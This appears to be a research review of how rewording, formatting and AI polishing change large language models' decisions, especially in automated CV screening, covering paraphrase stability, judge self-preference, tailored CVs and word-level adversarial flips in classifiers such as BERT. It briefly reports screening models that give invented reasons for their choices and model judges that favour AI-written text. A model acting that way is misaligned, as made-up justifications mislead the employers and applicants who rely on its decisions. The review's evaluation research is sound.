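The first term measures how much some questions are harder than others, and the second measures how much results change when the same question is reworded. Two models can differ in both terms and still have the same average score. For example, two models might both score 50% under every wording. If one always answers the same half of the questions correctly, its second term is zero. If the other answers every question correctly under half of the wordings, its first term is zero and its second is 0.25.

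For some of the models tested, the second term accounted for up to half of the total. The changes included typing errors, extra symbols and paraphrases, and paraphrases usually did less damage than typing errors. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their figure includes any random variation and is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

A researcher comparing models can often rely on the average result. But an applicant receives one decision about one CV, and gains nothing if another applicant's result changes in the opposite direction. A classifier that screens individuals therefore needs to give stable results for each item.

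In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) studied a task much closer to screening. They tested 25 models that judged text by choosing from a small, fixed set of labels. The benchmark has 880 items, and each model judged an item under two wordings of the instruction. The researchers also repeated the unchanged instruction to measure how much the verdicts varied by chance. Their results also bear on the remedy that Hua and colleagues recommend, because a model judge is itself a prompted classifier.

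One instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another asked whether it was "accurate". Both required a yes or a no. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on all 250 statements when the researchers repeated an instruction, but changed 4.4% of its verdicts when they switched to the other wording. All its answers were readable, so neither random variation between runs nor errors in reading the answers explain these changes.

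Across the judges, rewording lowered agreement by more than repetition did on every task:

| Task | Average extra loss of agreement |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the response that people preferred | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |

Much of the instability in the coherence ratings comes from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. When they adjusted for the likelihood that models from one company share weaknesses, only the effects on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than two points, the smallest loss they considered important.

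It is still unclear whether the paired instructions mean the same thing. The researchers checked that both versions use the same labels and that neither reverses the question, but nobody independently judged whether the pairs ask for the same decision. Such a mismatch affected an earlier version of the benchmark, in which one template swapped the meanings of yes and no and inflated the disagreement for every judge. The researchers withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark.

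### Paraphrases that change the meaning

A changed decision counts against a classifier only if the correct decision stayed the same. Many early attacks did not meet this condition. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined the synonym attacks of Alzantot and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues. People compared the original and altered texts and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The average was 2.70 for the first attack and 3.28 for the second, both below the paper's threshold of 4. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier that changes its decision from positive to negative after that edit is arguably correct.

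The wording of the question to annotators also matters. Earlier studies often asked people whether two texts were similar, but a pair can look similar and differ in a single word that changes the meaning. Morris and colleagues asked directly about meaning instead.

"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" made the attack by Jin and colleagues stricter. It raised the required similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, set a high minimum for the similarity of whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. People now agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning. The attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on a set of film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on a set of business reviews. The stricter limits probably excluded some genuine synonyms too, so the fall overstates how many of the original successes were faulty. The attacks that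 still succeeded show that the classifier had some real failures.

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) later confirmed the problem, finding that four widely used methods of choosing substitutes produced many words that made the sentence ungrammatical or changed its meaning. For example, a synonym dictionary may list words for a different sense of the original word.

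Even a few faulty paraphrases can distort a flip rate. Suppose 5 of every 100 paraphrases change the correct decision, and a classifier rightly changes its answer on all 5. If it also wrongly changes its answer on 5% of the other 95, there will be about ten flips, and about half of them will be correct. Deliberately searching for paraphrases that cause flips can make this worse, because the search may also collect faulty paraphrases. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people gave the same verdict on a sentence's sentiment before and after a synonym swap for 85% of ordinary examples, but for only 71% of the vulnerable examples that a search had found.

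Recent studies check their paraphrases more carefully, though the quality still varies. *Say It Another Way* (2025) had people assess 4,452 machine-written paraphrases, and they found uneven quality even among the five versions of a single input. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, people agreed with the automatic checks on about 95% to 98% of the pairs from the three tests other than GSM8K. Romanou and colleagues used a looser criterion, requiring only that a change preserve the correct answer and the information needed to find it, and 99.8% of the cases that people or a model judge checked met it.

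Strict readers can reject a paraphrase over a small detail. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), one question asked which two terms describe weather. A paraphrase turned the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators objected because the question asked for terms and the new option gave descriptions.

CVs contain many borderline pairs of this kind. "Led a team of six" and "helped lead a team of six" share four words but describe different roles. "Managed six people" shares only the word "six" with "led a team of six", although for most jobs the two state the same fact. A check based on shared words would therefore rate the wrong pair as closer in meaning.

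A better check is whether each statement must be true if the other is. Someone who helped lead a team may have been a deputy, so "helped lead" can be true when "led" is not, and the pair fails. Annotators for *Hallucination-R1* (2026) followed a rule that a paraphrase must not add, remove or change important people, things, relations or conditions. The pair fails this rule too, because the applicant's relation to the team has changed.

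Whether a flip between the two phrases is a mistake still depends on the vacancy. If the job requires sole responsibility for a team, a CV with the weaker statement should fail. If it requires only experience working in a team, both versions should pass, and a flip is an error even though the meanings differ. If the advertisement asks for "leadership experience", careful readers could disagree, so a researcher should report the pair separately. A test of a CV screen therefore has to compare the facts in each rewritten CV with those in the original and with the job's requirements.

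### The same decision in a different format

A classifier often has to return its decision in a format that other software can process, such as JSON. *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) measured the decision and the format separately. Eight open models had to sort 4,000 news articles into four categories and return each article's category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases in JSON. The researchers wrote one instruction and three paraphrases of it, and ran each version three times.

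To compare decisions, they accepted any output in which they could reliably identify the category, even if the JSON was faulty. The table shows five of the models, with ranges across the three paraphrases.

| Model | Same category in all three runs of the original instruction | Same category after rewording | JSON found in both outputs after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.7% | 94.1–95.4% | 30.3–97.5% |
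| Hermes-3 8B | 97.2% | 90.1–96.0% | 97.7–98.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.2% | 90.8–92.8% | 95.2–96.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 87.8% | 82.7–93.9% | 14.6–91.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 34.0% | 20.4–35.4% | 4.0–34.8% |

With two of the three paraphrases, Qwen2.5 gave valid JSON under both wordings for only about 31% of the articles, but it chose the same category under both for 94% to 95%. In one example, it correctly labelled an article as sport but left out the brackets that mark a list, so a program that accepts only valid JSON would have recorded a failure.

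The decisions were not perfectly stable either. Hermes-3 kept its format almost every time, but its category did not match for 4% to 10% of the articles after rewording. The mismatch rate across three runs of the original instruction was only 2.8%.

Olmo-3's results are harder to interpret. Maiti and Chowdhury conclude that rewording affects its decisions as well as its output format. But it gave the same category in all three runs of the unchanged instruction for only 34.0% of the articles, close to the 34.7% for which it produced JSON every time. Many of its apparent changes may therefore be missing answers rather than different ones.

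Format errors are a distraction when measuring what a model can do, but they may decide the outcome for an applicant. If an employer's software treats an unreadable answer as a rejection, a missing bracket has the same effect as a changed decision. Researchers who test a complete screening system should therefore count format errors, but record them separately from flips.

### What a sound test needs

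A test that can tell these causes apart needs four things:

- Repeated runs of each unchanged prompt. A model that often contradicts itself has less agreement left to lose, so it can look insensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result if the model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.
- Paraphrases that people have checked against the decision the classifier must make. If time is short, they should check the pairs that flipped first, because faulty paraphrases are likely to collect there.
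- Results for every item under every wording, so that gains and losses can't cancel out.
- Answer reading that accepts any clear statement of a label and counts unreadable answers separately. People should check a sample of these readings, whether a program or a model judge made them.

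## Does rewording a CV change who gets through the screen?

Rewording a CV can change which applicants an automated screen prefers, even when the facts stay the same. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), six small language models changed between 28% and 46% of their comparisons between candidates after a rewrite. Many of these changes were probably between a tie and a narrow lead, so the share of comparisons in which candidates swapped places is likely lower. Some studies of AI-written CVs report larger effects, but the rewriting in those studies often changed the content as well as the words.

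### How a language model screens CVs

Screening software gives the model one or more CVs and either a job description or a list of requirements taken from it. The model can return a pass or fail, a score, a verdict on each requirement, a choice between two applicants, or a ranking of several. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six such formats on 210 CVs for 14 jobs, using four models. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a plain pass or fail did. When a model compared two CVs, its choice depended partly on which one came first.

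Other screens calculate how similar a CV is to the job advertisement. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, a and b, and often measures their closeness by cosine similarity,

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The employer assumes that a CV resembling the advertisement belongs to a suitable person, without asking a model whether the applicant can do the job.

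With either method, an employer may shortlist everyone above a threshold or fill a fixed number of places. If there are five places, the relevant margin is the gap between the fifth and sixth applicants, so one applicant's rewrite can push another off the shortlist.

### The same facts in five presentations

Chen and Xiao wanted to change how a CV reads without changing what it shows about the candidate. They took 17 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of jobs and the skills and tasks they involve, and listed the requirements for each. They then invented six candidates per occupation: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. The candidates differed in skills, years of experience and achievements, and the researchers knew in advance which of the 102 were stronger.

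Each candidate's CV came in five presentations:

- the original, with bullet points
- a wordier version that repeats the same facts
- a version in paragraphs instead of bullet points
- a version with the smoother tone of AI-polished prose, but no new skills
- a version with the kind of damage that occurs when software extracts text from a document, such as lines in the wrong order.

Before scoring, a program checked that each version preserved the facts. It rejected a CV if a required fact was missing, if the rewrite added a skill from the job's requirements, or if the text revealed the candidate's level. Of the 510 CVs, 505 passed. This check is stricter than many paraphrase tests in earlier studies because it covers both missing and added facts. But it uses fixed rules, and a rule that checks for a skill could miss a change from "led a team" to "helped lead a team".

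The models scored each CV separately against the job's requirements, so the order of the CVs could not affect the result. Chen and Xiao then compared the scores of candidates i and j:

D(i, j) = sign(sᵢ − sⱼ).

The result, D, is +1 if candidate i has the higher score, −1 if candidate j does, and 0 if they tie. The six candidates for each occupation form 15 pairs, or 255 across the 17 occupations. After removing the CVs that failed the check, the researchers had 1,000 cases in which they could compare D for a rewritten pair with D for the same pair in its original presentation. A flip is any case in which D changes. Validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the stronger candidate gets the higher score, so a tied score counts as a failure.

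The table gives the results, including Kendall's tau, which is again the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap.

| Screening method | Validity | Flip rate | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 29.6% | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.644 | 41.4% | 0.630 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.611 | 31.1% | 0.732 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.576 | 45.6% | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 37.7% | 0.682 |
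| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.551 | 28.5% | 0.762 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.488 | 4.0% | 0.992 |
| TF-IDF (keywords) | 0.476 | 5.2% | 0.979 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the highest validity, meaning it was the best at finding the stronger candidate, but it still flipped its decision in almost three cases out of ten. Mistral-7B had the second-highest validity and the second-highest flip rate. Llama-3.2-3B flipped least of the six models but was the worst at finding the stronger candidate. An employer therefore can't use validity to predict flip rate, or the reverse.

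Prompting models in the chat format they were trained on improved validity more than stability. This format puts special markers around each message, and Chen and Xiao tested three models with and without it. The format raised Llama-3.1-8B's validity from 0.622 to 0.781 and lowered its flip rate from 35.7% to 29.6%. Gemma-2-2B's validity doubled from 0.287 to 0.576, but its flip rate rose from 36.3% to 45.6%.

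The study also reports Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate for each type of rewrite: 47.2% with extraction damage, 40.4% with AI polish, 38.0% with paragraphs and 25.2% with added words. Extraction damage is not rewording in the usual sense, but excluding it lowers Qwen's average only from 37.7% to about 35%. Qwen was one of the weaker judges, so other models may react differently to each type.

The two keyword methods, BM25 and TF-IDF, hardly ever flipped. They give a CV points for words that also appear in the job's requirements, with more points for words that are rare in the whole collection. Chen and Xiao deliberately kept many phrases from the requirements in every version of a CV, so the keyword scores barely changed. Outside this test, an applicant might write "managed six people" where the advertisement lists "team leadership", and a keyword method would give no points for it. The keyword methods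 also ranked candidates poorly, putting the stronger one ahead in slightly less than half of the pairs.

### How many of the flips are reversals?

The study also counts a change from a tie to a win as a flip, even when the scores hardly move. For example, two candidates might both score 70 before the rewrite, then 71 and 70 after it.

Such cases are probably common. Without the conversation format, Gemma-2-2B scored the stronger candidate higher in only 28.7% of pairs, while random guessing without ties would do so in about 50%. The most likely explanation is that Gemma often gave both candidates the same score.

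Kendall's tau also suggests that many of the flips involve ties. Llama-3.1-8B has a tau of 0.755, which would mean that about 12% of pairs had swapped places if there were no ties, because (1 − 0.755) / 2 ≈ 0.12. Its flip rate is 29.6%. For Mistral-7B, the same calculation gives about 19%, compared with a flip rate of 41.4%. Complete reversals therefore probably make up less than half of the flips. Changes into or out of a tie can still matter to applicants, since an employer with one place left has to choose between tied candidates.

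A fifth of the 255 pairs also consist of two candidates at the same level. These pairs should tie, and even the smallest change in either score breaks the tie, but this never puts a weak candidate ahead of a strong one.

The test may understate the problem in another respect, because both candidates in a pair always had the same presentation. If AI polish raises every score by five points, the increase cancels out when both CVs are polished. In a real pool, some applicants polish their CVs and others don't, so those five points could decide who gets an interview.

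Another limitation is that the CVs describe invented people. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV-sorting system in use, the model that generated the test CVs wrote longer ones for stronger candidates, so sorting by length alone put all 75 of the best candidates in the top 75 places. A screen tested on such CVs could look valid just by rewarding length. Chen and Xiao's six models are also small and open, with at most 8 billion parameters, so their flip rates are not estimates for the strongest current models or for complete commercial systems.

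### Identical CVs with different scores

Chen and Xiao do not report how often the models changed their comparisons when scoring the same CVs twice, so we can't tell how many of the flips came from the rewriting.

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) shows how large the noise can be on two commercial platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, which score how well applicants match a job. The campaign group used free trials of both. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), it created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then submitted one real CV for each role to all ten of that role's listings.

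Talenteria gave the same legal officer CV scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the same technologist CV scores from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent with the technologist CV, giving it 28% in eight of ten cases. Talenteria's scores still varied when the testers submitted the same CVs ten times to a single listing.

The wording never changed, so it didn't cause any of this variation. The variation may come from random sampling inside the model or from something else in the platform's software.

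With a pass mark of 6, two of the ten legal officer scores would have led to rejection. If each submission has an independent 80% chance of passing, two submissions of the same CV will get different decisions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An applicant whose CV was rejected and then passed after a rewrite would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the new wording helped. The 32% is a rough estimate because it is based on only ten scores.

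In a later trial, Privacy International set a pass mark of 6, but the platform applied it inconsistently. It automatically rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Talenteria (2026) replied that AI scoring "may involve some variability" and that qualified people may also weigh the same CV differently. The company has since replaced the GPT-4-generation model used in the trial with GPT-5, so scores may now vary more or less than they did then.

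Newer models' scores also vary from run to run. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had nine models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, score each application four times from 1 to 10. For every model, the average standard deviation between runs was at most half a point. Ten scores with a standard deviation of half a point would typically span about 1.5 points, a little less than the 1.73 points on Talenteria. Pagan and colleagues averaged the runs before comparing applications, which reduces this noise.

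### Do larger models judge CVs better?

Larger models are much better at finding the stronger candidate, and most of them also identify when two differently worded CVs show the same qualifications. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CVs based on 186 real job descriptions. For each job, a language model wrote a CV that met exactly the required qualifications. It then made a weaker candidate by removing one, two or three of these, and a stronger one by adding one to three qualifications that the employer preferred but did not require.

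Nine models then compared the CVs in pairs and could decline to choose. To make pairs of equally qualified candidates, the researchers copied a CV, reworded it without changing the qualifications, and added details that suggested each candidate's race and gender, such as a name or an award. The correct response to these pairs is to decline.

The table shows six of the models. The ranges come from using two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write the CVs.

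| Model | Chose the stronger CV, one qualification apart | Chose the stronger CV, three apart | Declined to choose between equal software engineers | Declined to choose between equal nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
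| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% | 94% |

Llama 3.1 8B, the best judge in Chen and Xiao's study, picked one of two equal software engineers over the other 82% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 1% of the time. This suggests that Chen and Xiao's flip rates would be lower with larger models, but it doesn't prove it, because a model can rate two CVs as equal side by side and still give them different scores separately.

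A model can also do well on equal pairs simply by declining often. Llama 3.3 70B almost always declined to choose between equal candidates, but it also declined in many cases where one candidate was clearly better. Across the nine models, the median share of errors that came from declining was 93%. Many real screening systems don't let the model decline, so when two candidates are equal, it has to pick one based on something irrelevant to the job.

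We can't tell from the equal pairs how much of the problem is due to wording, because the two CVs also differed in their order and in the details suggesting race and gender. Castleman and colleagues read some of the models' explanations and found invented reasons, such as "better formatting" for a CV formatted much like the other.

The researchers also phrased the instructions in three ways and found similar overall scores with each. Individual decisions may still have changed even though the totals were similar, as happened in the tests with exam questions.

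Validity fell by an average of nine percentage points when the researchers used real CVs from an online forum instead of invented ones, mostly because the models declined to choose more often. Claude Sonnet 4 still chose the stronger software engineer 92% of the time and GPT-5 87% of the time. Real applicants for competitive jobs may be more closely matched than these pairs, and the models made most of their errors on pairs that differed by only one qualification.

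### When the same model writes and judges

Many applicants now ask a language model to improve their CV, and the employer may use the same model to judge it. Language models tend to give higher ratings to text they wrote, which researchers call self-preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) measured this with 2,245 CVs that people wrote before AI writing tools became common.

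The researchers changed only the summary at the top of each CV, which was typically about 50 words long. A model received only the rest of the CV and wrote a new summary of similar length. The same model later saw the old and new summaries in random order and chose the stronger, without seeing the rest of the CV or a job description.

Xu and colleagues define the bias as the model's chance of choosing its own summary minus its chance of choosing the applicant's. If a model picks its own summary in 91 of 100 pairs and the applicant's in 9, the bias is 82%. A model with no preference would have a bias of zero.

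The models might have chosen AI summaries because they were better written, so the researchers adjusted statistically for length, vocabulary, tone, sentence structure and similarity to the rest of the CV. After this adjustment, the larger models still had biases of 67% to 82%, with GPT-4o the highest. The bias was 28% for Mistral-7B and 12% for the 3-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2. The researchers also asked people to compare some of the summaries. The three models in this comparison consistently chose their own summary, even when the human judges preferred the applicant's.

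The study doesn't isolate wording as well as Chen and Xiao's does. The new summary draws on the whole CV, so it can mention a promotion or qualification missing from the original summary. One applicant's original summary was only three words long. The adjustment covers style and overall similarity, but nobody checked that both summaries contained the same facts.

In a second version of the experiment, which comes closer to pure rewording, the model revised the applicant's own summary, with instructions to improve its clarity and wording while preserving the experience and qualifications. The bias was generally smaller, but still above 90% for some models. So polishing alone can strongly sway these models when the summary is all they see.

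"Self-preference" may also be too narrow a term. When Xu and colleagues compared summaries by different models, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. After adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to those of GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3-70B, but only by 12% and 15.5% respectively. LLaMA showed little preference for its own. Much of the large bias against human-written summaries may therefore be a preference for a style that many models share.

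To estimate the effect on a shortlist, the researchers simulated screening in 24 occupations, 30 times each. Every pool had five candidates with two CVs each, one with the human-written summary and one with the model's summary. The model chose four of the ten. Depending on the occupation, a CV with the model's summary was 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen, with the biggest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. If the 60% figure means that the ratio of the two chances was 1.6, then on average about 2.5 of the four places went to CVs with the model's summary and 1.5 to CVs with the human-written one. This advantage is much smaller than in the direct comparisons, but some applicants would still miss out on an interview because of it.

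Pagan and colleagues found still smaller effects when newer models judged a cover letter together with the CV. Eleven models each wrote a letter for each of 500 candidates, and nine of them scored the applications. The largest average gain for any writer was 0.45 points on the ten-point scale when the judges saw only the letters, and 0.12 points when they also saw the CV. In that second setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured its own letters most, by 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no self-preference. Models apparently rely less on style when they see a candidate's full record.

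These small differences can still change results near the cut-off. In the worst combination of writing models, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which model wrote their letters. The study compares AI-written letters only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the newer judges still prefer AI text to human text.

### Can an employer remove the preference?

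Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to instruct the model to focus on the content and ignore whether a person or an AI wrote it. The second was to take a vote among the original model and two small models that showed little self-preference, the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 3.2.

| Model | Bias before | Bias with the instruction | Bias with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
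| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction worked well for LLaMA but left most of the bias in place for the other two models. The vote lowered the bias more, but adding random votes could have a similar effect. Suppose GPT-4o chooses its own summary 91% of the time and the other two voters choose at random. GPT-4o's summary then wins about 70% of the time, because when GPT-4o votes for it, only one of the other two has to agree. The bias falls from 82% to 41% without any improvement in judgement.

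The small models may choose better than chance, but the study doesn't measure whether the panel still finds the better candidate. Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model related to these, was already among the weaker judges in Castleman and colleagues' test. An employer who uses the panel could therefore get a screen that is fairer but worse at picking the better candidate. Voting over several wordings of the same CV is a different method from this panel vote.

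### Tailoring a CV to the advertisement

Applicants often ask a model to tailor their CV to a particular job, not just polish it. Privacy International's testers did this by giving ChatGPT the job listing and a list of previous employers. The resulting CVs scored higher than the testers' own on both platforms, although they left out university names and still contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]".

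These CVs omit some facts from the originals and borrow phrases from the listing, so they are not rewordings. The higher scores may simply reflect matching keywords. The test also involved only two people, and the scores were noisy, with Manatal giving one of the ChatGPT CVs both 55% and 78%.

*Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) studied tailoring on a larger scale and tried to separate the effect of new wording from the effect of new claims. The study uses real CVs and job postings from before ChatGPT, in eight occupations. Three open models rewrote the CVs to fit a posting, using four prompting strategies, and repeated the process up to ten times. After each rewrite, Pappalardo ranked the applicants by how similar their CVs were to the posting.

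A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five in a pool of 20. The CVs became more like the posting and more like each other. When applicants' scores move closer together, smaller differences decide their order.

Much of the apparent improvement came from invented content. Pappalardo checked every rewritten sentence against the original CV and found that 37% to 74% had no support there. Such a sentence might credit an applicant with software they had never mentioned using. If an applicant's rank changes because of a false claim like this, the change doesn't count as a flip under rewording.

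Pappalardo then replaced or removed the unsupported content. This undid nearly all of the gain in similarity to the posting and made the CVs less alike. But more than a third of the original top five, or about two people, still lost their places.

Wording probably explains part of this remaining change, but perhaps not all of it. Checking each new sentence against the old CV detects additions but not omissions. If the model dropped a relevant qualification while rewriting, the CV could pass this check and still make the applicant look weaker. Chen and Xiao's check would have rejected such a CV for the missing fact. Random variation in the scoring is a less likely cause here than on the commercial platforms, because calculating a similarity score normally gives the same result each time for the same text.

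The similarity score is only a stand-in for a real screen, and a language model that reads the CV might give different results. Some evidence suggests that the two methods agree on large differences between candidates. Pagan and colleagues used cosine similarity to divide candidates into a stronger and a weaker group, and each model's ranking of the CVs matched this division for 86% to 94% of candidates. But agreement on two broad groups doesn't mean that a language model would choose the same top five, or replace the same people after a rewrite.

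If Pappalardo's result holds in real screens, an employer who checks every claim in a tailored CV will catch the invented experience but may still interview different people than they would have chosen from the original CVs.

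## Why can one word change the result?

A word changes a classifier's decision when it moves an item's score across the threshold. If the score is already near the threshold, a small change is enough. Researchers understand this part well, but they know less about why a word that leaves the facts unchanged affects the score at all. Small classifiers often associate a word with a class because the two occurred together in the training data. The evidence from larger models is less complete.

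### Items close to the threshold

Suppose a classifier accepts an item when the log-odds of "accept", log(p/(1 − p)), are above zero, which means the probability p is above 50%. One item has log-odds of +0.4, and replacing a word with a synonym lowers them by 0.6, to −0.2. The probability falls from 60% to 45%, so the classifier rejects the item. If the same synonym lowers another item's log-odds from +3.0 to +2.4, the probability falls only from 95% to 92%, and the classifier still accepts it.

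Difficult items flip most because the evidence for the two classes is nearly balanced, which leaves a small margin. Suppose rewordings shifted the log-odds by random amounts, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.6. One rewording would then flip the item at +0.4 about 25% of the time, and the item at +3.0 less than once in a million times.

Real models show the same pattern, though less clearly. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents and apostrophes from French texts or added typing errors, then tested six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They sorted each model's correct answers on the unedited texts into four groups by margin, the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. In all six models, the group with the smallest margins had the highest share of answers that became wrong. Zhang and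 colleagues also linked uncertainty to instability in their experiments with invented words, though the link was weaker.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* measured how well uncertainty predicts whether a model's answer will flip when a question is paraphrased. It tested two models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. In random pairs of one question whose answer flipped and one whose answer didn't, the model was less certain about the one that flipped about 82% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

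Random variation also has its largest effect near the threshold. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a language model judged answers as wins, ties or losses. Repeating the judgement with identical instructions changed 43.4% of the verdicts where the margin was zero, but only about 5% at the two highest margins. Repeated runs of the original wording therefore matter most for borderline items.

Some changes to a prompt leave the decision alone but use up its margin. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage of text. They defined the margin m as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and found that the passage changed it in a fairly regular way:

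new m ≈ a × old m + b.

When the model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered questions about whether an object was in the picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. A margin of +0.4 would become −0.83, turning a yes into a no. A margin of +3.0 would shrink to +0.60 and stay a yes, but the synonym from the earlier example would now bring it exactly to the threshold.

Wang and colleagues attribute the shrinking to attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens using weights that add up to one. An added passage takes some of that weight, leaving less for the image and the question. The models were small, and the experiment added text rather than rewording it, but it shows how two changes together could flip a decision that neither would flip alone.

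Rewording can change a decision even when the model's margin is large. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* describes an X-ray for which the medical model MedGemma-4B answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" with a margin of +8.75, a probability above 99.9%. When the question became "Is pleural fluid present?", the margin fell to −0.625 and the answer changed to no. Pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs, so the new wording moved the margin by more than nine units without changing the question's meaning.

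### How a word becomes evidence for a class

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to make the correct labels more probable. Any word that is more common in one class helps with this, even if it is not a reason for the label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high for examples containing "never" as for other examples, probably because people asked to write a contradicting sentence often added a negation.

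The natural logarithm of 2.86 is about 1.05, so a classifier that looked only at this word would raise the log-odds of "contradiction" by about 1.05 whenever the word appeared, which is more than enough to flip a borderline item. But the word can also appear where there is no contradiction, since "she never eats meat" follows from "she has always been a vegetarian". An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal the problem, because its sentences usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same pattern.

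A trained model doesn't necessarily use every pattern in its data. To test whether a classifier relied on a suspicious pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit each example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. A second model checked the edits. If the classifier relied on the pattern, the probability it gave to the label associated with that pattern should fall. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, relied on nine of the ten patterns tested. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same sentence pairs, relied on six. For film and review sentiment, the method found no patterns that the classifiers relied on.

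### How many decisions can one word flip?

In one set of experiments, inserting the word "online" into business news repeatedly made a classifier label it as technology news. Technology articles may well use the word more often, but a report about a bank's online sales is still business news. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) used such cases in *Single Word Change is All You Need* to develop two measures of how strongly single words can affect a classifier's decisions.

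A word's flip capability, κ (kappa, unrelated to the agreement measure of the same name), is the share of correctly classified texts in which replacing a single word with it can change the classifier's decision. A classifier's robustness, ρ (rho), is the share of all text-word pairs in which no such replacement changes the decision.

For n texts and a vocabulary of V words, let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if word j can flip text i in at least one position, and 0 if it can't. Then

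κⱼ = (A₁ⱼ + A₂ⱼ + … + Aₙⱼ) / n

ρ = 1 − (sum of all Aᵢⱼ) / (n × V).

By the first formula, word j contributes n × κⱼ to the sum of all Aᵢⱼ. Adding up the contributions of every word and putting the total into the second formula gives

ρ = 1 − (κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κᵥ) / V.

Robustness (ρ) is therefore one minus the average flip capability (κ). Suppose three words can flip two, one and none of four texts, respectively. Their κ values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.25. Three of the 12 text-word pairs flip, so ρ is 0.75.

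Xu and colleagues calculated exact values for BERT by trying every word in every position. Of the roughly 30,000 words in its vocabulary, 95% could each flip BERT's classification of at least 6.5% of news articles, and 95% could each flip at least 12.4% of film reviews. Among the most powerful 0.1%, about 30 words, some could flip as many as 38.7% of the articles or 49.4% of the reviews. BERT's robustness was 90.9% for news and 83.8% for reviews.

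In an MIT article, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, Chandler (2025) makes the stronger claim that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all reversals in some applications. In the paper, almost half is the share of reviews that a very powerful word can flip, not a share of all reversals. With a robustness of 83.8%, the average word can flip 16.2% of the reviews, so the κ values of 30,000 words add up to about 4,860. Thirty words, or 0.1% of the vocabulary, can contribute at most 30 to this total, or 0.6%. A few words are unusually powerful, but the weakness is spread over almost the whole vocabulary.

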